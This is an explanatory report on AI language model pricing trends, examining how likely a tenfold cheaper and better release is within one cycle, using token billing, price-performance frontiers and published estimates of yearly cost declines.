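# How likely is a tenfold cheaper and better AI model within one release cycle?

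## What a tenfold cheaper and better release would mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a report or working software. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them over the internet and charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Each company releases a successor every few months, and in the second half of 2026 the successor was often both more capable and cheaper. Mills reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers all had new releases in a single week of that September, most of them at prices that would have looked implausibly low a few months before.

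A forecast that one developer's next release will be "ten times cheaper and better" extends that pattern. The forecast can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Distinguishing them requires some terms, mostly about billing.

### How developers charge for use

Developers meter text in tokens, short runs of characters. A token of English is about four characters or three quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a million tokens is around 750,000 words. A model's list price has three main parts, each stated per million tokens:

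- Input is the text that the customer sends.
- Output is the text that the model generates, and on current price lists it typically costs five times as much as input. It includes "reasoning" tokens, the working that a model produces before its visible answer, so a two-line reply can carry a long bill.
- Cached input is text that the model has already processed and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. Anthropic charges between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal input price for it, depending on the model.

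The bill is a sum, which OpenAI sets out for its business customers in this form:

cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Anthropic's *Pricing* works through a coding session on its model Claude Opus 5.5, with 50,000 input tokens at $4 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $20. The tokens cost 20 cents and 30 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, at 20 cents per million, the input side drops to 4.8 cents and the total from 50 cents to about 35. (There is also a small hourly charge, left out here.)

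A model has separate prices for input, cached input and output, so any single figure for "the price" is a weighted average. In its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis assumes seven cached tokens and two input tokens for every output token. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the input and output prices the same and cut the cached price from $1 to 25 cents. With Artificial Analysis' weights, the average price fell by about 7 percent. TechSpot reported that Anthropic expected the same change to save about 25 percent on typical work and up to 45 percent for agents (models that work through many steps on their own). In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) estimated savings of 70 to 75 percent for coding agents, assuming that cached input makes up nearly the whole bill.

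Price comparisons also need to hold the service level fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists half the standard price for work that can wait and double for a fast mode, so the price of the same model can differ fourfold on the same day.

### List price, serving cost and price per task

The list price is what the developer charges, and the serving cost is what the developer spends on chips, electricity and everything else needed to run the model. Outsiders rarely see the serving cost, and the two can move separately. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reported a 20 percent saving in serving cost. The rest of the price cut didn't necessarily come out of profit, since OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but the gap shows that nobody can infer costs from list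 prices alone. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a partial exception. Any company may run them and undercut the others, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect their prices to be close to the cost of the hardware.

Buyers care about a third quantity, the price per task, which is the number of tokens needed to finish a piece of work, including failed attempts, multiplied by their prices. Two models with the same token prices can differ widely in price per task because one generates more tokens to reach an answer. The price per task also varies within a single model, because turning up its "reasoning effort" usually uses more tokens at the same price per token. The amount of text in a token can change too. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens, with Opus 4.7, so the same page can have different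 token counts on older and newer models. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar argues for a broader measure, the whole cost of a successful outcome, including human oversight and the cost of errors.

A model's price per token and its cost per task can fall by very different amounts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it cut input and output prices by 20 percent (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). By OpenAI's figures, the new model also scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It was therefore 1.25 times cheaper per token but more than three times cheaper per task on that test. Token prices can also overstate the saving if a model with cheaper tokens needs many more of them.

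### Tiers, flagships and the frontier

Each developer sells several tiers of model for different kinds of work. From cheapest to most expensive, OpenAI's are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, and Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday use. A developer's flagship is its most capable generally available model. At the start of December 2026, the flagships were GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI and Fable 5.2 for Anthropic. This definition excludes models like Anthropic's Mythos line, which the company was offering only to vetted partners when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) appeared.

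Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2 and 10 cents for Haiku 5.5 (for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens), an eightyfold difference. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna differ by the same ratio. Both companies always have a model on sale at a tenth of their flagship's price or less, so a new one would be unusual only if it matched the flagship's quality.

Economists typically combine price and quality by plotting every model on a chart, with price on one axis and a test score on the other. A model is "dominated" if another is both cheaper and better, and the models that nothing dominates make up the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the frontier because a buyer who cares only about price and score has no reason to choose anything else. In their data for November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle parts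 of the frontier, and proprietary models made up most of the top. A price cut alone can put a model on the frontier. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

### Three readings of the forecast

With that vocabulary, "ten times cheaper and better" splits into three claims.

On the fixed-capability reading, the forecast comes true if any new model from the developer matches or beats an earlier one at a tenth of the earlier model's price or less. On the same-tier reading, a model's direct successor in the same tier must be better and cost a tenth as much or less, so a new Sol would be compared with the old Sol. On the flagship reading, the new flagship must beat the old one at a tenth of the old one's price or less.

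In this invented example, a developer replaces all its models on the same day. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, input first and then output, and scores are out of 100 on an unspecified test.

| Tier | Old price | Old score | New price | New score | Price fall within the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (flagship) | $10 / $50 | 60 | $8 / $40 | 72 | 1.25 times |
| Middle | $4 / $20 | 52 | $2 / $10 | 66 | 2 times |
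| Small | $2 / $10 | 44 | $1 / $5 | 61 | 2 times |

The new small model scores 61 at $1 and $5, while the old flagship scored 60 at $10 and $50. The price fell tenfold at slightly higher quality, so the release meets the fixed-capability reading. It falls well short of the same-tier reading, because no tier's price fell by more than half, and even further short of the flagship reading. The developer could truthfully advertise the launch as "ten times cheaper", but a customer who stays with the flagship would save a fifth.

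Any release that satisfies the same-tier reading also satisfies the fixed-capability reading, because a direct successor that is better at a tenth of the price is also a new model that beats an earlier one at a tenth of the price. So does any release that satisfies the flagship reading. Fixed capability is therefore the easiest of the three to satisfy, and a forecaster can't consistently give it a lower probability than either of the others.

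The flagship reading is usually the same-tier reading applied to the top tier, but developers sometimes rearrange their model tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI put Astra, at $10 and $50, above Sol, which had been the top of the GPT-5.6 family. The price of OpenAI's flagship went up as a result, although the price of a Sol model went down.

The fixed-capability reading also depends on the age of the earlier model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that Luna performed comparably to the frontier models of a year before at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is about a seventeenfold fall in cost, but it took a year. A forecast about one release cycle has to compare the new model with one that was still current when the cycle began.

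The other is the choice of test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows the cheaper Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of the flagship, Fable 5.2, on one rating of knowledge work (1800 against 1785) and behind it on every other measure where both have a score. Judged by that rating alone, Opus 5.5 matches the flagship at half the price. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores 67.7 percent against the flagship's 74.2. The reading is harder to satisfy when it requires a model to match on more tests.

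### Which old price to compare with

A model's price can change while it is on sale, so the size of the price drop at the next release depends on which old price is the baseline. OpenAI's Luna is the clearest case. According to Woolf's timeline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26, 2026, at $1 for input and $6 for output, then cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20 on July 30. GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 at $0.10 and $0.50. That was 10 times cheaper on input and 12 times cheaper on output than the old model's launch price, but only 2 and 2.4 times cheaper than its reduced price. On price alone, the same-tier reading was therefore met in under three months if the launch price is the baseline, and missed by a factor of about five if the reduced price is.

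The old model's launch price is a suitable baseline for measuring how far prices fell over a whole cycle, including through cuts to that model's price. Its price on the day the new model is released is better for measuring what the new model added, and is the stricter baseline if the developer has cut the price since launch. Such cuts often come months into a model's life, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), though Luna's came within weeks.

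Promotional pricing can affect whether a new model counts as tenfold cheaper. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 through November 30, 2026, and at $4 and $20 from December 1. A successor at $0.40 and $2 would be ten times cheaper than the December price but only five times cheaper than the November price.

### How long a release cycle lasts

Most release cycles in 2025 and 2026 lasted one to six months, and two to three months has been common lately. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, as TestingCatalog reported, and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following June, after at least GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. It released its top-tier model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 sixty days after Opus 5. The extreme case is GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released one week after GPT-6 Sol.

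"In one release" and "within a few months" are separate tests, because six months can include two or three successors in the same tier. Three successive price cuts of a little over half each would add up to a tenfold reduction.

### From a yearly rate to a few months

Researchers usually state price trends per year. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, find that the price of a given benchmark score fell by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Converting such a rate to a shorter window takes one formula. If a price falls by a factor of r over twelve months at a steady proportional pace, each month divides it by the twelfth root of r, and m months divide it by

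r^(m/12)

At a rate of 10 times a year, the fall is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8 times, in three months and 10^(1/2), or about 3.2 times, in six months. Successive falls multiply, so the three-month figure is the fourth root of ten rather than a quarter of ten, which would be 2.5.

| Fall per year | Fall in 3 months | Fall in 6 months | Months until tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 25 |
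| 5 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 17 |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 12 |
| 13 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 11 |
| 64 times | 2.8 times | 8.0 times | 7 |

For the cost of a task to fall tenfold in m months, it must fall at a yearly rate of 10^(12/m). For six months, that is 100 times a year, so even 64 times a year is too slow. For three months, it is 10,000 times a year. At that rate, a task that cost $100 in January would cost one cent the next January.

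No steady trend of a believable size produces a tenfold release in three months, so such a release would have to be a jump well above trend. That is possible because prices fall in steps. The lowest price for a given score stays the same until somebody launches a model or cuts a price, and then it drops at once. The yearly rate is an average over these drops. If prices were falling tenfold a year, a single tenfold drop would bring twelve months of decline in a day, and the average would still hold if prices then stayed flat for most of a year.

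A single developer's price can also fall by more than the market's. The fixed-capability price follows the cheapest adequate model from any developer. A developer's own old price may be far above that, in which case part of the fall only brings it level with rivals. The yearly rates don't help with the flagship reading, because they track a fixed level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose over the same period, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

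## Three views of how likely it is

Most people who write about AI prices agree that the price of any given level of capability falls fast. They disagree about how much of that fall can come in a single release, and about whether buyers of the newest models benefit from it at all. Most of them wrote about price changes over years or across the whole market rather than about one developer's next model, so a forecaster has to work out what each position implies for one company over a few months.

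### Tenfold steps are close to the normal pace

The best-known statements of this view come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, he suggested that systems at the level of GPT-5.2 could be roughly 100 times cheaper to run by the end of 2027, according to IT Brief UK. In March 2026, according to Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. He put the gap between the two models at 16 months.

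These claims cover different periods, so the table converts each to a yearly rate. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) dates the January meeting to the 26th, about 23 months before the end of 2027.

| Altman's claim | Fall | Period | Yearly rate | Same pace over 3 months | Same pace over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule (February 2025) | 10 times | 12 months | 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
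| GPT-5.2's level by end of 2027 (January 2026) | 100 times | 23 months | 11 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| o1 to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1,000 times | 16 months | 180 times | 3.7 times | 13 times |

The January forecast applies the 2025 rule over two years. The March figure is much larger and also the least reliable. Altman immediately added that he might have the timeline wrong and that it could have been a little longer. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, gives 18 months and a rate of 100 times a year. Altman didn't name the hard problem. He offered the number as his favorite of the many efficiency statistics that people in the industry like to cite, and anyone choosing a striking example will choose a problem on which the cost fell a lot.

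Still, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured a fall nearly as steep in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks the cost and capabilities of AI. They looked at the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. By their estimate, the cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year.

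Another of Altman's numbers is less accurate. *Three Observations* supports the tenfold rule with an example, which Willison quoted at the time: the price per token dropped about 150 times between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. By OpenAI's list prices, the drop was fivefold for a customer who sends three tokens for each one received. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o at $5 and $15. The 150 figure fits GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o at 15 cents and 60 cents. On the same mix, it was about 143 times cheaper than GPT-4.

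So Altman's example seems to compare an old flagship with a new small model. From flagship to flagship, the price fell by a factor of about 4 a year, well short of the rule the example was meant to illustrate. From the old flagship to the small model, it fell by a factor of about 40 a year, but that comparison holds "a given level of AI" constant only for work on which the small model was as good as GPT-4. The answer therefore changes tenfold depending on whether we use the flagship reading or the fixed-capability reading.

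Altman gave two reasons at the BlackRock event to expect the pace to continue. Reasoning models are new, and in his view developers are still "doing things in dumb ways" when they train and run them. He also thinks engineers under pressure tend to do better than anyone expects, and he credited the people who write low-level chip code and design data centers as well as those who build the models. OpenAI was also designing its own chip solely for running finished models, and wanted it to be the cheapest to use even if it wasn't the fastest. OpenAI has since similarly argued that work on its infrastructure, models and products lowers the cost of serving all of them.

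In the same conversation, Altman said demand was growing so fast that he was hoping for "a miracle" in efficiency per watt. That explains why OpenAI badly wants the savings, but a shortage of computing power also gives a seller a reason to keep prices up. Altman acknowledged this, saying that without enough capacity, either OpenAI can't sell or the price gets very high.

Applying a yearly rate to a single release requires two more premises. The first is that prices fall fastest soon after a capability first appears. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at the start and more slowly later. At that initial rate, a tenfold fall takes a little over six months. The second is that a small model sometimes matches the old flagship, so the price of that capability drops by the full difference between the tiers on the day the small model is released.

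OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！GPT-6.1价格打骨折，被曝要融资超2000亿* (2026) that the new model matched Astra on coding and professional tasks at a fifth of the price. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold price cut is 70 percent of the way to a tenfold one.

A week earlier, OpenAI had claimed a larger ratio for GPT-6 Sol. *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 9 percent of the cost. This elevenfold gap is between two companies' models, so it doesn't count under any of the three readings.

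This is a good case for the fixed-capability reading over about six months, but a much weaker one over the two or three months that now separate many releases. Even if prices fell 180-fold a year, they would fall only 2.4-fold in two months, so the rest of the tenfold drop would have to come from a small model catching up at the right moment. Altman doesn't claim a tenfold drop for a single release in any of these statements. His figures, like any rate for a fixed capability, don't apply to the flagship reading.

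### The fall is fast but steady

Prices can fall tenfold in a year without falling tenfold in any one release. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain gave a version of this view in February 2026 while discussing whether the high running costs of new models last.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to improve their models, helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Longer outputs add to the cost of every use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each new request adds to the cost of running the model.

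Ord also argued that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. He took his numbers from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, which showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model use 100 times more computing power per question raised its score from about 20 percent to about 80. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 percent to 66, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20 percent to 80 would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more training. Ord checked this estimate against OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5 and found it broadly consistent. If he is right, further progress will come largely from spending more on each use, and advanced capabilities will stay expensive to run.

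Denain's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that hard new tasks often need more steps and that whoever runs them first pays for those steps. But Ord's evidence on running costs came from models that were state of the art at release, so it couldn't show how much the cost of the same capability falls afterward. That cost falls as small models learn from the outputs of large ones, models reason in fewer tokens, and chips and serving software improve. Denain estimates that these changes together cut the cost by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. In his example, a job that needs a $50,000 run today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two years if the faster rate holds.

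He was also skeptical of the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, the chart had few points for estimating a slope, and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison he cites, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

Ord and Denain can both be right about running costs, because Ord describes a capability on the day it first appears and Denain describes it a year later. Neither covers the first few months, which matter most for a forecast about one release cycle. At Denain's rate, costs would fall less than twofold in three months and two- to threefold in six. He thinks the true rate could be lower, because models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, small models trained on a larger one's outputs seem more brittle, and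 benchmarks probably overstate how good those small models are.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used similar reasoning a year earlier about DeepSeek-V3. This model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, came close to leading American models on some important tasks, with a reported training cost of about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that the low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, though many people saw the model as a sudden jump.

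Amodei's argument starts from compute multipliers, improvements that let a developer reach the same result with less computing. Companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find ones of about 2, and "every once in a while" find ones of about 10. He guessed that these improvements and better hardware were together cutting the cost of training a model of given quality by a factor of about four each year. A new model could therefore cost three or four times less to train than American models from about a year before. Amodei counted another factor of two because DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models. Together, the factors of four and two meant that a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been "totally normal". He added that one of those American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not the billions that people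 were comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million.

Most of this concerns the cost of training, not the price customers pay. Amodei does give one price comparison: Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That is a 6.3-fold price drop per year, which is inside Denain's range, though it compares models from two companies. Amodei was also defending export controls, and as the head of a competitor he had an interest in making DeepSeek look ordinary, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives. It is also a useful way to test any claim of a tenfold improvement, by asking how much time passed between the two models, how much quality the buyer gave up, and how much of the improvement is left after allowing for both.

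GPT-6.1 Sol does fairly well on this test. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall by a factor of about 1.2 in 26 days. If Sol really was as good as Astra, that steady trend leaves a factor of more than four unexplained. Astra may have been a much larger model than the work required, or OpenAI may have charged a premium for it while nothing else was as good. In either case, the rest of the fall came from the gap between two tiers, which a yearly average doesn't capture.

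Replacements within a tier look more like what Denain and Amodei would expect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with GPT-6 versions in September 2026, both improved on benchmarks and cost half as much or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI attributed the price cuts to better caching and changes in how it runs the models. A two- or threefold fall in price per cycle is therefore a sensible starting point for the same-tier reading. Amodei's rare tenfold multipliers make a larger fall possible, although he doesn't think companies use them to charge less.

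### Old capability gets cheap while the newest stays expensive

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, compares AI models to cars. Each year, last year's car is cheap and the new one isn't. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026), he calls this "model-year" pricing and describes it with two curves.

The price of a fixed capability has fallen. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and three years later models that matched it cost 6 cents. That thousandfold fall works out to Altman's ten times a year. But the price of the best model available, in Watkins' words, "does not fall; it resets". OpenAI's first reasoning model launched at $60, the same price as GPT-3 at its debut.

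He attributes the difference to competition from open-weight models, which holds down the price of anything those models can do. The newest capabilities have no open-weight substitute yet, and they take more computing to provide. Consistent with this, Altman said at the BlackRock summit that China led in cheap use of models two generations old while the United States led at the frontier.

OpenAI's later prices fit the word "resets" well. GPT-4o cut the flagship's output price from $60 to $15 in spring 2024. That was real progress toward the flagship reading, but OpenAI reversed it within months by adding o1, a more expensive kind of model, at $60. GPT-6 Astra launched at $50 in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. Over about five years, the output price at the top of OpenAI's range has fallen by a third.

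The people most optimistic about falling costs give a theoretical reason to expect this. *Three Observations* opens with the claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step up in intelligence costs a constant multiple of the last. Amodei illustrates the same relationship with an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent.

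Suppose that a developer has the $10 million model and finds a tenfold improvement in efficiency. It can now choose among several successors:

- It can solve the same 40 percent for $1 million, which is ten times cheaper and no better.
- It can solve 60 percent for the same $10 million, which is much better and no cheaper.
- It can solve 50 percent for about $3.2 million, which is better and about three times cheaper.

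A successor that solved 50 percent for $1 million would need an efficiency gain of about 32 times. A model that is ten times cheaper and also better therefore requires more than a tenfold gain, and much more if it is substantially better. The example uses training costs, but Amodei says that shifts in the training curve also shift the cost of running a model.

The developer would also have to want the cheaper option. Amodei thinks it usually won't, because a smarter system is so valuable that companies spend the whole saving on making one. He was describing training budgets, and companies might treat the price of a finished product differently. But if they treat running costs the same way, a big breakthrough would lead to a better flagship model at about the same price.

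The best research evidence on this side comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen. That cost depends on both the number of tokens used and the price per token, so it can rise even when a flagship's list price stays the same or falls.

Altman seems to accept this point. He expects running models on a single problem to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions, when the problem is valuable enough. In an October 2026 interview, he said OpenAI had put about $10 million of computing into one mathematical proof, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). By June 2026, cost was the second most common concern customers raised with him, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Fortune (2026) found companies setting defaults that steered employees away from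 frontier models toward mid-priced ones such as Terra and Sonnet.

Complaints about bills are weaker evidence than they look, because a bill also depends on how much AI people use. Watkins gives the example of a unit of AI work that cost a dollar last year and costs 10 cents now. If a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, the bill rises from one dollar to five. That may well be what happened to corporate budgets, but a forecast of a cheaper model is about the cost of the same work. The example counts against the forecast only if the new model needs more tokens for the same job. If customers have moved on to bigger jobs, the old job did get ten times cheaper.

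His argument is still strong on the flagship reading. OpenAI priced the next Astra only 20 percent lower, even though its own GPT-6.1 Sol had come close to Astra at a fifth of the price. Watkins can cite the same month's releases as evidence that flagships stay expensive, though an optimist can count GPT-6.1 Sol as a near miss on the fixed-capability reading.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the question. Altman and Denain both track a fixed level of capability, while Watkins is mainly interested in the newest one. None of them directly discusses the same-tier reading. They also disagree about some of the facts.

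The three views differ on how fast prices fall each year. Denain's rate of 5 to 10 times a year and Altman's of 180 times can't both describe the typical capability. Over six months, Denain's rate would cut the price by a factor of two or three, and Altman's by a factor of 13. Roodman and Bye's average of 13 times a year is much closer to Denain's rate, but their estimate for a capability's first months is closer to Altman's.

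The likelihood also depends on how unevenly prices fall, even if everyone agrees on the average rate. If most releases stay near the trend, a tenfold step needs a long cycle or a lot of luck. But if developers regularly release small models that match their own flagships, it could happen several times a year.

The technical sources of the savings matter because they may not last. Altman expects that there is still plenty of waste to remove. Denain suspects that small models will reach a limit, at least when they work as agents. Amodei describes mostly small, frequent gains, with an occasional large one that nobody can schedule.

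A company can also cut a price without any technical gain by accepting a smaller margin. It can do that overnight, so margin cuts could explain price drops far larger than the trend, like the fivefold one in September. But it can't give up the same margin twice, so a forecaster who mistakes such a cut for a technical trend will expect too much of the next release.

Finally, these writers measure different costs. Altman's thousandfold fall is in the cost of an answer, his 150-fold fall is in the price of a token, and Watkins is worried about the cost of a whole job. These measures can diverge widely when a model works for hours on its own and someone has to check the result.

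## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Altman's tenfold and Denain's five- to tenfold are rules of thumb. Researchers who have measured the yearly fall in price report factors from less than 2 to 900. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they priced, which capability they followed, and when. The range that suits a forecast about one release cycle is much narrower.

Most of the measurements share a method. The researchers pick a test and a score, look up the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and track how its price changes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, defines the quantity for a single model as the smallest expenditure x at which

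s(x) ≥ target score

where s(x) is the score that the model gets on a budget of x. Some models can't reach the target on any budget, so they have no price for it. The measure can therefore track how fast GPT-4's abilities became cheap, but it can't put a starting price on work that no model could yet do. It bears on the fixed-capability reading, and only indirectly on the other two.

### Prices per token

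*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) gives the widest range of estimates. It uses well-known models' scores on six tests as thresholds and tracks the token price of the cheapest model that reached each one. Depending on the threshold, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

One of their performance thresholds is the original GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. These models successively set the lowest price for reaching that score. Prices are per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

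| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33 percent | Price | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 2.5 times |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 2.5 times |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 12 times |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 3.8 times |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 1.1 times |

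From the first row to the last, the price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, equivalent to a factor of 27 a year. Epoch AI's published rate for this bar is higher, at a factor of 40 a year, because Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the prices, and that line falls from $53 to 8 cents. The end date affects the rate even more. The same first-to-last calculation in May 2024 would have given a factor of 130 a year, but the price then barely moved for seven months.

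The largest price drop, 12-fold, took one week. It came from switching from a French company's model to an American company's, Claude 3 Haiku, so it wouldn't count as a tenfold release by one developer. The drop also depended on the exact threshold, because Haiku scored 33 percent and a threshold one point higher would have excluded it. A 33 percent threshold is weak, since guessing on a four-option exam gets 25 percent.

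The 900-fold rate is even more fragile. It is the rate for matching GPT-4o's score of 53 percent on the same exam, and it rests on four models over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December, with the last drop, from $2.19, due to Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft. Without Phi 4, DeepSeek-V3 would have brought the price down to 48 cents two weeks later, about a 16-fold fall since May instead of a 62-fold one. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

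These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Denain, a colleague at Epoch AI, wrote that they weren't ideal evidence because they didn't account for reasoning models or for tasks where longer outputs are worthwhile. He also thought they were unusually vulnerable to contamination, where a test's questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data and raise its score.

### Prices per answer

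Token prices are a poor guide to the price of an answer from a reasoning model, because models can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same result. Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million for the same score. That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost about three times as much, so the price of that score fell roughly threefold in eight months. This is equivalent to a fall of about fivefold a year, the bottom of Denain's range.

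Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, also allow for failed attempts. Their measure is the expected cost of getting one correct solution. If attempts are independent, that is

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that it succeeds

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. A 4-cent model that succeeds one time in ten has a higher cost-of-pass, 40 cents. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among available models, or a human expert's if the expert is cheaper. Including the expert gives a starting price even for problems no model can solve. Gundlach and colleagues quote yearly falls from this work of 24.5 times on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, and 3.23 times on the harder AIME 2024. For coding, an analysis of the tests WeirdML and Aider estimated that the cost of a given score halves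 about every two months, which compounds to 64 times a year.

Gundlach and colleagues have the most fully documented estimate. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a test, from Epoch AI's records, and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider was charging at the time, from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices covering 93 models, since a model whose price changed appears more than once. They then fitted this equation to each test:

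log(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(S) + β₂ × t + ε

P is the cost of running the test on a given model at time t, S is the model's score as a fraction, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The logit of a score, ln(S ÷ (1 − S)), stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in log price between models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

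Their main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier.

| Test | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

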